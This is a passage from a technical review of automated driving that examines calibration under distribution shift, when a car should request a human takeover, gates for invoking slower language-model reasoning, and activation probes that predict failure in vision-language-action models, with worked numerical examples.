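Video frames are the simplest case. A 20-second failed crossing filmed at ten frames a second produces 200 frames but only one failure. A developer who counts every frame could appear to have 999 failures after five failed crossings. Luo and colleagues avoided this by taking one trajectory from each recorded scene.

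Failures can also be correlated across a fleet, even if the bound holds for each one. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver, who will rarely meet more than one such failure, but more to a company with many cars. If dark traffic lights produce a misleadingly low score at one junction, a power cut may produce the same low score at fifty junctions. The miss rate varied little between their random test sets, but each trajectory came from a different scene, so this is almost no evidence of how fifty cars would fare in the same power cut.

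Weather and darkness can change the miss rate a lot. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), a small university project, applied a related method to a camera-based object detector, with a limit of 20% on the share of objects missed. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. In a separate set of bad-weather images, it missed 25% in fog when one threshold was used for all conditions.

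A new city may change local rules, signals and road layouts, but its effect on a score is hard to predict. Long and colleagues found that moving from Boston to Singapore barely changed the scores when they studied predictions of other vehicles' paths on nuScenes, so they tested a change from straight driving to turning instead. A shift can also make a threshold too cautious. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), prediction regions calibrated on slow traffic to contain 90% of vehicles' paths contained 99.8% in faster traffic, because fast vehicles drive straighter. In a handover system, such excess caution would cause more needless requests.

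Software updates change both the scores and the failures. A new planner may handle half of the recorded failures correctly and fail in places where the old one succeeded, so developers have to replay the old cases and look for new ones. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that changing only the safety margins can invalidate a guarantee, because the vehicle then behaves differently. Other road users also respond to the change, an effect that Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call endogenous distribution shift. For example, if an update makes a car hesitate at junctions, other drivers may start to cut in front of it, creating situations that were rare in the calibration data.

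Detecting a shift does not show how much harm the shift does. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight prediction tasks on supply-chain data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and more than 70% on others, while standard shift detectors raised the alarm for all eight. Such an alarm is a reason to recalibrate, but a fleet operator cannot tell from it whether the old threshold is still usable in the meantime.

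### Remedies and their price

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each condition. Taylor and colleagues did this and brought the detector back within its 20% limit at night, but it then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for each to trigger a fallback. The system must also identify the current condition, and their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog. For handover requests, each condition needs its own recorded failures. With three cities and four kinds of weather, a 5% bound in each combination would require at least 12 × 19 = 228 failures.

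Developers can also leave a margin for new conditions. Suppose they want to miss at most 5% of failures and assume that new conditions will add at most two percentage points to the miss rate. They can then aim for 3% on the recorded failures, which raises the minimum number of recorded failures from 19 to 33. If they allow for five points or more, the margin uses up the whole 5%, and the car has to request a handover every time.

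But nobody knows in advance how large the change will be. Long and colleagues tested such margins on photographs with added noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. Under noise, the standard method's coverage fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the severest, against a target of 90%. Their best usable correction kept its guarantee only at the two mildest levels. Another version kept its guarantee at higher levels, but partly because it often failed to rule out any labels. Under mild blur, it accepted all 1,000 possible labels in 34% of trials, much like a car that requests a handover at every junction. *When Environments Shift* (2026) reports that a robust method of this kind kept its planned safety level under several shifts, but it was tested only in a simulator.

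Other methods use data from the new conditions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data, which a fleet in a new city can collect quickly, to estimate how much coverage has been lost. This may help less with missed requests, since the bound depends on failures and unlabelled video does not show which crossings would have failed. Binny and Dixit account for the reactions of other road users by recalibrating repeatedly as the vehicle's behaviour changes, and they give conditions under which this process converges. Each round needs new data, so the method suits frequent events better than failures that happen once in several thousand crossings.

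Even with these remedies, calibration still requires data on recent failures from the place where the car drives. An operator that enters a new city with data on only a few dozen old failures from elsewhere has weak grounds for claiming a 5% miss rate there, and almost none for 0.1%.

### When the person knows more than the car

The decision to ask depends on the human's chance of failure, *h*, as well as the system's own, *p*. Passing each decision to either a model or a human doesn't change how well calibrated the model's probabilities or the human's judgement are. In their June 2026 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the burden of calibration moves to the rejector, their name for the component that chooses between the two.

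The rejector needs separate estimates for the cases where the human is better. If remote assistants do well at dark junctions by day and badly at night, a rejector that uses one average figure for both will request help too rarely by day or too often at night. Many existing designs give the rejector the scene but not the model's output. Nalisnick and colleagues recommend including both, so that the rejector doesn't have to estimate separately where the model is confident.

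If the human relies on information the system cannot observe, even a perfectly calibrated score is not enough. Suppose a car meets 10,000 dark junctions that look identical to its cameras. At 1,000, a police officer is directing traffic where only the driver can see. At the other 9,000, a driver who has just looked up from a film is more likely than the car to misjudge whose turn it is.

| | Crossings | Failures if the car decides | Failures if the driver decides |
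|---|---|---|---|
| No officer | 9,000 | 45 | 180 |
| Officer out of the cameras' view | 1,000 | 55 | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 181 |

If the car correctly estimates that it fails 1% of the time and the driver fails 1.81% of the time, it should never ask the driver to take over, and 100 crossings fail. If it could ask only when an officer was present, 45 + 1 = 46 would fail. Neither temperature scaling nor a conformal threshold can prevent the other 54 failures, because the car has the same score in both rows.

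The loss arises only when the hidden information changes who should decide. If the driver were more reliable in both rows, the car would ask every time, whether or not it knew about the officer. Calibrated requests can still help, but the theorem means that some bad decisions will remain however good the calibration is, and that these will be concentrated where people have information beyond what the car's sensors provide.

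A driver can draw on a wider view, sounds and knowledge of the local roads. At Level 3, however, the driver may be watching a film and use none of this until the car issues a takeover request, so the system can't determine whether a request is worthwhile without making it. A driver who happens to look up can avoid this problem by taking over without a request, but the design can't rely on that because it allows drivers to look away.

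A remote assistant who sees only the car's own images may interpret them better than the car does, but the rejector can in principle learn from past answers when this is the case. The control centre can still receive information that the car lacks, through a notice from the power company, a call from the police or reports from other cars. The fleet operator can send much of this to the cars automatically. The cars would then need to request assistance less often, which would help a fleet with too many requests.

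Their proof assumes that the human and the model are both calibrated, treats all errors as equally bad, and leaves out the time a person has to respond. They tested nothing on the road. Real handovers are harder than the case they analyzed, so the limit on what a rejector can achieve probably applies to them at least as strongly.

When hidden information matters, Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting it only near the boundary between asking and not asking. A fleet could have its assistants note what decided their answer whenever a car's score was close to the threshold. If assistants often noted an officer at the kerb, out of view, adding a camera would probably help more than recalibrating the score.

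## Choosing when to run slower, costlier reasoning

When an automated driving system is uncertain, it can run a stronger model before asking a person for help. In a fast-slow design, a quick planner drives the whole time, and a slower model runs only when its help is worth the delay and computation. The slower model is a large language model or a vision-language model, which also takes images. It may run on board or in the cloud, or it may be the same network as the planner in a slower mode that writes out its reasoning.

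In the cost rule, the slow model's chance of failure replaces *h*, and its computing time and delay make up *A*. Both are much easier to measure for a model than for a person, because developers can run the same simulated scene with and without the slow model as often as they like. That is a large part of why research on when to run slow models is ahead of research on when to call humans, and why nearly all of it is done in simulators.

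### What the gates read

The crudest designs have no gate and call the slow model on a fixed schedule, such as every fifth frame (one time step of the camera and planner). Others call it when the scene looks difficult, judging by traffic, weather or road layout. *ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that several difficulty gates were tested in an earlier system, VLMPlanner, and none scored higher than calling the slow model at every frame. With the best gate, the system scored slightly lower but ran much faster.

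A gate can also use uncertainty estimates. FASIONAD runs its slow model when its fast planner's waypoints, the future positions it plans for the car, are uncertain. Ang and colleagues doubt that such estimates stay calibrated in rare scenes with a lot of interaction, though they did not test FASIONAD. Newer gates use the driving model's hidden state, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output, or simulate how much help would improve the plan.

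Difficulty and uncertainty both describe how well the quick planner does alone, but the gate's decision should depend on how much the slow model would improve the plan. Suppose that at one junction the quick planner and the slow model both fail 10% of the time, because a lorry blocks the view for both. At another, the quick planner fails 2% of the time and the slow model 0.5%. A gate that responds to uncertainty may well run the slow model at the first junction, where it doesn't help, and not at the second, where it would prevent three-quarters of the failures.

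### Learning from the outcome of whole routes

*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried to learn this difference directly. It used SimLingo, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and text and outputs driving actions. SimLingo normally writes a passage about the scene at every frame before it outputs a path, but it can skip the writing.

They first ran it both ways on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator. Each route contains one hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing or a car cutting in, and a run succeeds if the car arrives in time without a traffic violation. Writing raised the success rate by more than ten percentage points on 14.5% of the routes, lowered it by more than ten on 23.6%, and made no clear difference on the other 61.8%. The significance test has a 15% chance of a false positive in each direction on every route, so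 luck probably accounts for some of the routes where writing appeared to help or hurt.

The gate works as follows at each frame:

1. SimLingo processes the image and its instructions up to the point where it would start to write.
2. The gate takes the hidden state of the last layer at that point, which is 896 numbers.
3. A small network with one layer of 128 units turns these into a score between 0 and 1.
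4. If the score exceeds 0.66, SimLingo writes its passage first. Otherwise it outputs a path immediately.

The gate has 0.11 million parameters. SimLingo stays frozen, which means that training the gate changes nothing in the driving model.

Nobody labelled any frames by hand. Ling and colleagues ran about 400 training routes, separate from the test routes, five times with writing and five times without. A route got the label 1 if

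success rate with language − success rate without > 10 percentage points

and 0 if not. With five runs each way, success rates move in steps of 20 points, so a single extra success is enough for a 1. If a route succeeds half the time in both modes, it will still get a 1 about 38% of the time by chance.

Giving every frame of a route the same label is also crude, since the written reasoning may matter for only a few seconds of the drive. The researchers therefore made a finer set of labels by laying the car's tracks from both modes over a grid and comparing speed, acceleration, heading and violations in each cell. They kept the label 1 only where the two modes differed most. They then trained the gate on about 670,000 frames, using a mixture of both kinds of label. The driving runs took about 1,200 hours on A100 graphics processors, and training the gate took less than a tenth of an hour.

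On Bench2Drive, SimLingo succeeded on 66.91% of routes when it wrote out its reasoning at every frame and 69.55% when it never did. With a gate deciding when to write, it succeeded on 76.18% while writing at 21% of frames. That is about 15 more routes out of 220 than without writing, and nine percentage points above SimLingo's published 67.27%. A gate that chose 20% of frames at random reached 70.01%, so the gain comes from the timing of the reasoning.

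Gates based on speed, acceleration, steering or scene complexity reached between 70.1% and 71.8%, hardly better than random gates. The complexity gate is the most informative of these because it was a network of the same design, trained on difficulty labels instead of outcome labels. Its poor result suggests that the outcome labels matter at least as much as the hidden state. Ling and colleagues did not test outcome labels with simpler inputs, which would have separated the two effects.

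Longest6 v2 has 36 simulated routes of one to two kilometres. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for violations. The gate raised SimLingo's driving score from 22 to 36. Route completion rose from 70% to 84%, while the infraction score, where 1 means no violations, rose only from 0.38 to 0.43.

The mean time per frame on Bench2Drive fell from 1.40 to 0.55 seconds, a reported 2.54-fold speed-up. Frames where the model writes out its reasoning take as long as before, so the longest delay is no shorter. Even 0.55 seconds is slow for a moving car. The reported speed ratio of 0.09, or about 11 real seconds per simulated second, suggests that the simulator waited for the model. If so, the success rates don't reflect any harm the delay would cause on a road.

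A gate trained for one driving model is of little use to another. CriticVLA scored 73.11% with the gate trained for SimLingo, no better than the 73.33% it scored with no gate, but 76.04% with a gate trained for CriticVLA itself. Whether language helps evidently depends on the model as well as the scene, so developers who update the driving model should expect to retrain the gate.

Ling and colleagues also call the gate's scores well calibrated because SimLingo writes less often as the threshold rises, but this would happen with any score, even random numbers. Testing calibration would require comparing the scores with how often writing helped. The choice of 0.66 is also weakly justified. They divided the scale into thirds for harmful, neutral and helpful, although the training labels had only two values. In practice, thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8 all worked well.

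### Reusing advice and ignoring it

BLUE treats each frame separately, but advice from a slow model can stay useful for several seconds before it becomes outdated. Querying the model now also makes another query half a second later less useful. Ang and colleagues therefore trained their gate to make a sequence of decisions. At each frame, it can query the slow model, reuse the stored advice, or discard that advice and run the quick planner alone.

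The gate takes as input a summary of the current scene, the similarity between that summary and the stored advice, and the time since the last query. It also keeps a memory from frame to frame. The gate was added to AsyncDriver, in which a fast planner runs continuously and a language model with 13 billion parameters supplies advice.

The gate's training had two stages. First, AsyncDriver drove through 60 scenes of each of 14 types in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded real drives. The runs used fixed query schedules, ranging from every frame to every hundredth frame, as well as no queries at all, and the gate learned to copy whichever schedule had scored best in each scene. Reinforcement learning then improved on these schedules, using a reward based on nuPlan's driving score, minus a small penalty for each query.

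On a set of hard nuPlan scenes, in which other vehicles react to the car, AsyncDriver scored 65.00 when it queried at every frame. With the gate, it queried at 19% of frames and scored 67.28, and the average time per frame fell from 0.80 to 0.32 seconds. Querying at every fifth frame took the same time but scored 64.27. Choosing at random, in the same proportions as the gate, scored 62.79, which is again good evidence that timing matters. On a larger set of scenes, the gate raised the score from 75.41 to 77.78.

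The penalty per query plays the same role as *A* in the cost rule. Doubling the penalty lengthened the average gap between queries from 5.3 to 8.3 frames and lowered the score to 65.61. Halving it made the gate query roughly every second frame, but the score barely changed, at 67.25, so the extra queries brought no real benefit.

Ang and colleagues also tried a simplified gate on NAVSIM, which uses recorded real scenes. The planner proposes one four-second path per scene, and other road users do not react to it. The gate chose between a fast and a slow version of a second driving model, and the score rose from 90.8 to 91.4. Each scene involves only one decision, so this experiment does not test reusing or dropping advice.

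### Simulating the gain before the call

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, replace the learned gate with a calculation. Their car consults a vision-language model in the cloud, and it first estimates how much cheaper its plan would become if it knew the scene better. A plan's cost *J* rises with deviation from the intended route and with hard or jerky control, and the plan must avoid every obstacle. The expected planning gain is

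EPG = average of (*J*(cautious scene) − *J*(possible scene)) / *J*(cautious scene)

where the cautious scene enlarges each obstacle to allow for error, and the possible scenes are random samples of where the obstacles might really be.

Suppose an unidentified object at the edge of the lane forces a detour, giving the cautious plan a cost of 100. The software samples five possible positions for the object. In two of them the car still needs the detour, and in the other three it can stay in lane, at a cost of 70. The expected gain is (0 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 5, or 18%. If the object were on the far pavement, every plan would have the same cost and the gain would be zero, however great the uncertainty about it.

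The car requests a route from the cloud if the gain, minus penalties for the call and the expected delay, exceeds a threshold. It does so only if the route is also expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. The on-board planner keeps driving the car in the meantime, and it switches to the cloud's route only if the route arrives in time and a check confirms that the car can follow it.

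The formula can undervalue a closer look because it compares two plans, each scored in its own assumed scene. If a closer look would reveal a worse obstruction than the car had assumed, the plan scores worse and the formula counts this as a loss, even though the information might prevent a collision. Enlarging the obstacles should make such cases uncommon. But the simulation still omits any object the detector missed, and the samples vary only where objects are, not what they are, even though the cloud model is best at identifying objects.

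Chen and colleagues tested the whole system in a small set of CARLA runs. On one 110-metre route with four unfamiliar objects, the car made two cloud calls, compared with four on a five-second schedule, and finished in 22.4 seconds instead of 24.1. The reported 50% reduction in calls comes from this one route. In further runs with no unfamiliar objects or only one, the fixed schedule was slightly faster. With two, the new method was faster and its success rate was more than six percentage points higher, or about two runs in 30. In a scene with a slow truck, a well-timed call led the car to overtake instead of following, and it finished 26% sooner. Chen and colleagues assume throughout that a cloud answer is reliable if it arrives in time.

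### Is doubt a poor guide to benefit?

Uncertainty and benefit are different quantities. The two junctions above show that they can diverge, but not how often they do on real roads. The experiments in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* are less decisive than its title suggests. Chen and colleagues compared their method with fixed schedules and with a car that never called the cloud, but not with a gate triggered by uncertainty, so they have not shown that their method is better than such a gate. Their method also starts from uncertainty. It marks objects detected with low confidence as candidates for cloud help, which caught 61% of the unfamiliar objects in test images.

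Ang and colleagues came closer to a test when they added a confidence score to their gate's inputs. The result rose only from 67.28 to 67.33, so the score added almost no new information, at least in that system. The simple gates that failed on Bench2Drive used motion and difficulty, which are at best rough proxies for uncertainty.

A direct test would be easy because Ling and colleagues have released their code, data and logs. Someone could build a gate based on a measure of SimLingo's uncertainty, set it to allow writing at the same rate, 21% of frames, and run it on the same routes. If it came close to 76%, the distinction would matter little in practice. If it stayed near 71%, like the random gates, the case against uncertainty triggers would be much stronger.

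### When more reasoning makes the plan worse

In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call it over-reasoning when a model's plan gets worse because the model reasons at length about a scene that did not need it. In one of their examples, the road ahead is open, but with full reasoning the model detects a risk that does not exist and chooses an unnecessarily cautious manoeuvre.

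The planner is a vision-language model with two modes. In the fast mode, it outputs a manoeuvre directly. In the slow mode, it first fills in a template covering the conditions, the critical objects, the available lanes and the driving intention. Before either mode starts, a small network called the Arbiter takes image features from inside the model and estimates whether the scene is complex. The Arbiter's training labels came from rules that marked a scene as complex if it had traffic lights, darkness, bad weather, dense traffic or an obstacle in the car's path.

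In this open-loop test, the model proposed actions for recorded scenes but did not drive. Its answer counted as correct if it matched the labelled manoeuvre in both direction and speed, for example "straight" and "decelerate". On 574 scenes from NAVSIM, selective routing scored 80.14%, compared with 77.87% for always reasoning and 73.87% for never reasoning.

| Driving model | Test | Never reasons | Always reasons | With a gate |
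|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Simulated driving, routes completed without violation | 69.55% | 66.91% | 76.18% |
| AsyncDriver | Simulated driving, nuPlan score | 62.05 | 65.00 | 67.28 |
| ReCogDrive | Recorded scenes, traffic does not react, NAVSIM score | 85.98 | 84.13 | 87.00 |
| Dual-process planner | Recorded scenes, correct manoeuvre | 73.87% | 77.87% | 80.14% |

The gate does best in every row of the table. If slow reasoning never did harm, no gate could reliably beat using it every time, so the table is fair evidence that it does harm in some scenes. AsyncDriver gives more direct evidence. When Ang and colleagues removed the option to drop stored advice, the score fell from 67.28 to 66.71 with almost the same number of queries. In scenes with high sideways acceleration, the best fixed schedule was never to query. Ang and colleagues suggest that typical causes of harm are misjudged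 distances, imagined objects behind obstructions and misread local rules.

It is unclear whether reasoning does more harm than good overall. On average, it helped two of the four models and hurt the other two. For SimLingo, the difference between always reasoning and never reasoning is about six routes, and the model's published score varies by roughly two points between repeated runs. In the ReCogDrive comparison, also by Ling and colleagues, the two modes also differ in how they produce a path, because the model writes it as text in one and uses a separately trained planner in the other.

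The dual-process result is weaker than it looks. The gap between selective and constant reasoning is 13 scenes out of 574. Yang and colleagues also trained the model to answer simple scenes directly and to reason only about complex ones, so it had not been trained for the test in which they forced it to reason about every scene. This mismatch may explain some of the apparent over-reasoning.

Their reported time saving is also doubtful. They give average times of 402 milliseconds for the fast mode, 520 for the slow mode and 430 with routing, which is 17% less than always using the slow mode. Those averages imply that about 24% of scenes used the slow mode. Yet 428 of the 574 scenes are labelled "complex", and the Arbiter reportedly missed only 6.65% of them, so about 400 scenes, or 70% of the total, should have used it. That would put the average near 484 milliseconds and the saving near 7%.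 The reported figures are consistent only if the model reasons much faster about complex scenes than about simple ones, which would be odd.

The Arbiter also did worst where mistakes matter. On separate sets of about 100 scenes each, it sent 34% of the complex scenes in rain or snow down the fast path, and 39% of those that depended on reading traffic signs. Yang and colleagues suggest that bad weather hides the cues the Arbiter relies on, and that traffic signs are often small and off to one side.

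### Why these gates are not ready to call a person

None of the four papers tested a gate that summons a human, and a gate that is good at saving computation may be bad at deciding when to call one. In BLUE, if SimLingo fails a route in all ten runs, five with writing and five without, the difference in success rate is zero and every frame gets the label 0. The gate learns to leave the slow mode off, which is correct, since writing would not have helped. But a person is most needed on a route that the model cannot complete in either mode. A low score from this gate can therefore mean either that the car is driving well without writing or that it is failing in a way writing would not fix.

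A person also can't be called as often as a language model. At nuPlan's ten frames a second, AsyncDriver's gate queried the language model about twice a second, which no driver or remote assistant could tolerate. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of calls, but nobody has checked whether the highest-scoring frames are the ones where a person would do better. The developers also chose their settings for average performance and speed, without limiting the share of dangerous situations the gate may miss.

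Some of these methods could be adapted for handing over to a human. The cloud method's deadline check would make sense for a takeover request, with the driver's response time in place of the network delay. BLUE's labeling method would work in principle if developers had outcomes for the same situations with and without human help. Simulators can repeat a scene hundreds of times for a language model, but this is harder with people, who get tired and remember earlier runs. Failure probes need only a record of whether the system failed when it drove alone. That record is far easier to collect, but it can be used to estimate only *p*, so *h* would have to be estimated another way.

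## Predicting failure from a model's activations

A failure probe estimates *p*, the chance that the system's own plan will fail, from the activations of the network that made the plan. This assumes that the activations change recognisably before the behaviour visibly goes wrong, early enough for a person or a stronger system to help. The evidence for this is fairly good for simulated robot arms and weaker for real ones. None of the recent experiments tested such a probe on a car in traffic.

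Earlier monitors for automated driving mostly worked from outside the planner. Some researchers trained a separate network on recordings of past disengagements (when a test driver took over) to estimate from current sensor data whether another was near. Others used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary camera images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large error served as a warning.

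### How to build a probe

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, built a simple probe for OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters that controlled a simulated robot arm. They worked as follows:

1. At every time step, they copied the activations from one layer of OpenVLA.
2. In each failed run, their software logged when the arm first dropped its object, picked up the wrong one or stopped making progress. If it detected none of these, they used the time limit.
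3. They gave the last 20 or so steps before that moment the label 1 and steps more than 60 before it the label 0, and left out those in between. Every step of a successful run got a 0.
4. They fitted a logistic regression to the labels.
5. They set the alarm threshold so that 95% of the scores from runs with undisturbed images were below it.

The logistic regression computes a logit, *w*·*h* + *b*, and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function. Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of fitted weights and *b* is a constant. OpenVLA itself does not change. A separate step is still needed to act on an alarm, by stopping, calling a stronger model or asking a person.

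A logistic regression scores each step separately, while a recurrent probe also carries information forward from earlier steps, so it can respond to a slow drift. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of labelling failed runs for a recurrent probe. On a large set of simulated tasks, the probe detected failures early most often when they trained it on the steps before each failure and discarded the later ones. They argue that the later steps train a probe to recognize runs that have already failed instead of what leads to failure.

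### Good rankings, frequent false alarms

Researchers usually judge probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen step from shortly before a failure than to a randomly chosen ordinary step, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures that the probe catches. AUPRC depends on how rare failures are. A random score gets an AUPRC equal to the share of steps that precede a failure, which is 0.03 if 3% of steps do.

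Mahato and Ren covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. In the failed runs, a probe on layer 16 reached an AUROC of 0.972 but an AUPRC of 0.352. Averaged over thresholds, about a third of the steps the probe flagged came shortly before a failure. Another score, based on how much OpenVLA's actions varied when the image moved slightly, had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

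The same probe, without refitting, reached an AUROC of 0.689 and an AUPRC of 0.062 when the camera image was shifted instead of covered. So some of the signal carried over, but most of it was specific to the black rectangle or to something that came with it.

With undisturbed images, the probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43 of its 100 ordinary runs, but more than three warnings per run is far too many for a person to answer. Mahato and Ren also fitted and tested the probe on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. They describe the result as separating steps in hindsight, which is a weaker result than predicting failure in new runs.

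Elapsed time can also make a probe look better than it is. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulated arm tasks in which every failure lasts until the time limit and successes end sooner. An alarm based only on elapsed time would catch every failure, with false alarms on just 10.1% of the successes. When the researchers compared runs only up to the length of the shortest success, the alarm's AUROC fell to 0.5. Elapsed time may also have helped the OpenVLA probe, because in the failed runs used for training, the steps labelled 1 always came later than those labelled 0. A probe in a car could likewise learn that junctions are riskier than open road, which a map already shows.

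### Calling a stronger model

*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) used a probe to trigger a fallback, again only in simulation. SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter model, controls a robot arm. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a model about nine times larger takes over for at least 30 time steps. It returns control to SmolVLA once the score has stayed low for a while.

The probe uses 720 activations from the part of SmolVLA that produces actions, and Chen trained it on the first 30% of each run. The target for its conformal-style threshold is false triggers on 10% of the steps in runs that would succeed. The gate can't fire in the first fifth of a run or on more than 5% of the steps. The paper describes the probe as a two-layer network, but the released version is a logistic regression. Its file is ten kilobytes, according to Chen's *AEGIS* model card (2026).

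An early version read activations from the wrong place, where they did not change during a run, and its AUROC was 0.50. Nothing else failed, so a developer who hadn't measured the AUROC might not have noticed the mistake.

Chen ran 700 simulated episodes and repeated each from the same starting point with different triggers. In two control conditions, the larger model was active for a similar share of the time, but the switches did not depend on the probe.

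| When the larger model takes over | Failures rescued, of 646 | Successes spoiled, of 54 | Total successes, of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| When the probe fires | 65 | 10 | 109 |
| Blindly, at similar points in the run | 30 | 17 | 67 |
| At random | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| For the whole run | 206 | 8 | 252 |

Help triggered by the probe rescued about twice as many failures as either control, so the timing of the help mattered. The size of the advantage is less certain. Chen repeated 212 of the starts on other computers, where the simulator can produce a different outcome. When Chen redrew the results from these repeats 2,000 times, the median advantage over blind switching fell from 5.4 percentage points to 2.5, though it never disappeared.

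A simpler method, which returned to an earlier checkpoint and ran SmolVLA again, rescued 15.5% of the failures, compared with 10.1% for the probe and the larger model. Chen had planned to require AEGIS to beat this method. The comparison matters less for driving, because a car halfway across a junction can rarely go back and start again.

The spoiled successes are a bigger worry, because AEGIS rescued 10% of failures but spoiled 19% of successes. At those rates, it helps only if the small model fails at least 65% of the time. In this test, the model failed 92% of the time. If a model succeeded in 990 of 1,000 runs, the same gate would rescue about one run and spoil about 183. The spoiling rate comes from only 54 successes, and a competent human should spoil fewer, but the example shows how a gate that helps a bad driver can make a good one worse. Chen cites a study of language models in which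 a probe with an AUROC of 0.94 lowered task success by 26 percentage points because its interventions disrupted runs that were going well.

Tan, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *RL²-VLA*, found a similar asymmetry when they blended a second model's actions into those of a VLA. Blending reduced the error where the VLA's own actions were poor and increased it where they were already accurate, so they blended only when SAFE, a failure detector that uses the VLA's activations, predicted a failure. On a real robot arm, this raised the success rate by an average of 17.5% over the strongest alternative they tested. The result is encouraging for using probes to trigger a handover, but the fallback here was another motion model, which can take over immediately, unlike a human driver.

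### The kind of failure and the time left

An alarm is more useful if it comes with a reason. A remote assistant who learns that the car can't find a clear path can ask a better first question than one who learns only that something is wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their probe to predict which of ten kinds of failure was coming, such as a failed grasp, a misplaced object or a lack of progress. They used two VLAs on 228 simulated tasks and eight tasks with a real robot arm. They used Gemini, a commercial AI model, to label the time and kind of each failure from the videos, for about one cent per failed run.

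On new simulated tasks, the probe was up to 79% more accurate than always guessing the most common kind of failure. This relative gain makes the probe look more accurate than it was. The measure averages accuracy over the kinds of failure, so if all ten occurred in the test, constant guessing would score 10% and the probe about 18%. On new tasks with the real arm, the gain was only 8%. The activations evidently contain some information about what is going wrong, but not enough to choose between a takeover request and a stop.

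Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes no later than the moment the failure becomes apparent. That is stricter than most earlier tests, which didn't compare alarms with failure times. But an alarm one step ahead still counts, and a step in their simulated tasks lasts 0.4 seconds. For a takeover request, the useful lead time runs from the alarm to the last moment the person could still prevent the failure, which can come well before anything looks wrong.

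The evaluation score combined early detection and false alarms, and random alarms would get roughly 20%. When the training data lacked a whole skill, such as stacking, the probe scored 39% in simulation, compared with 30% for a recurrent version of SAFE. On new tasks with the real arm, the probe scored 26% and SAFE 25%, neither far above chance.

### New tasks and new software

Podolinsky and colleagues designed a method to limit both false alarms and missed failures. It gives no threshold if the calibration data can't support both limits. In simulation, it gave none in 4 to 7 of 14 trials at most settings. When it did give a threshold, both limits held on new runs of familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks the limit on false alarms held in only 40% to 86% of those trials, depending on the setting. Giving no threshold in such cases is sensible for a car because a developer learns before deployment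 that the probe isn't good enough.

Software updates degrade a probe more because they change the activations themselves. Jadhav and colleagues tested this on 434 recorded runs of real robot arms controlled by four VLAs. A probe that they fitted once and never updated had an already weak AUROC of 0.62 on its original task. After a switch to a new task and a newly trained version of the VLA, its AUROC fell to 0.536, barely better than chance. Changing the threshold couldn't fix this, because the probe no longer reliably scored failures higher than successes.

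The proposed remedy keeps most of the probe fixed and refits its last layer after every run, using only whether the run succeeded. This raised the AUROC after the switch to 0.656. Starting from scratch gave 0.613, even with knowledge of when the switch happened. Refitting takes about 2 milliseconds per decision on a small processor, but it needs a steady supply of failures. The arms failed often, but a car that fails once in 10,000 crossings would give the probe almost nothing to learn from in the weeks after an update, when the probe is most likely to be wrong.

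### One real alarm in 106

Rare failures also make most alarms false, even if the probe is good. Suppose a car's plan fails in one of every 10,000 decisions, and a probe catches 95% of the failures but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other decisions. In a million decisions, the probe catches 95 of the 100 failures and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 106 is real.

The general formula is Bayes' rule:

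share of real alarms = *πD* / (*πD* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the failure rate, *D* the share of failures detected and *f* the false-alarm rate. AUROC does not contain *π*, so it can't reveal the problem. The probe in this example would have an AUROC of at least 0.94.

An alarm may still be worth answering even if only one in 106 is real, because it raises *p* from 0.01% to 0.94%. That is above the 0.03% threshold in the first example of the cost rule, so the car should ask for help there, but below the 1.02% threshold at the quiet junction, where it should carry on. At one decision a second, though, this probe would set off about 36 alarms an hour, which would tire any driver or remote assistant and so increase *h*.

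For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 decisions to about one in 10,500. The robot studies are far from this rate. The lowest false-alarm limit that Podolinsky and colleagues tried was 10% of successful runs. If a car failed on one crossing in 10,000 and a probe with that false-alarm rate caught every failure, only about one in 1,000 of its alarms would be real. They calculate that at least 58% to 71% of their alarms were real, but only because failures were common in their tests.

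Checking every alarm with a second monitor can remove many false alarms. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the probe and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, 47% of the remaining alarms would be real, and the pair would still catch 90% of the failures. Two monitors that depend on the same camera images won't be independent, so the actual improvement would be smaller. Still, it makes more sense for the probe to trigger a larger model, which then decides whether to alert a person, than for the probe to alert the person directly.

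### What planners represent before a crash

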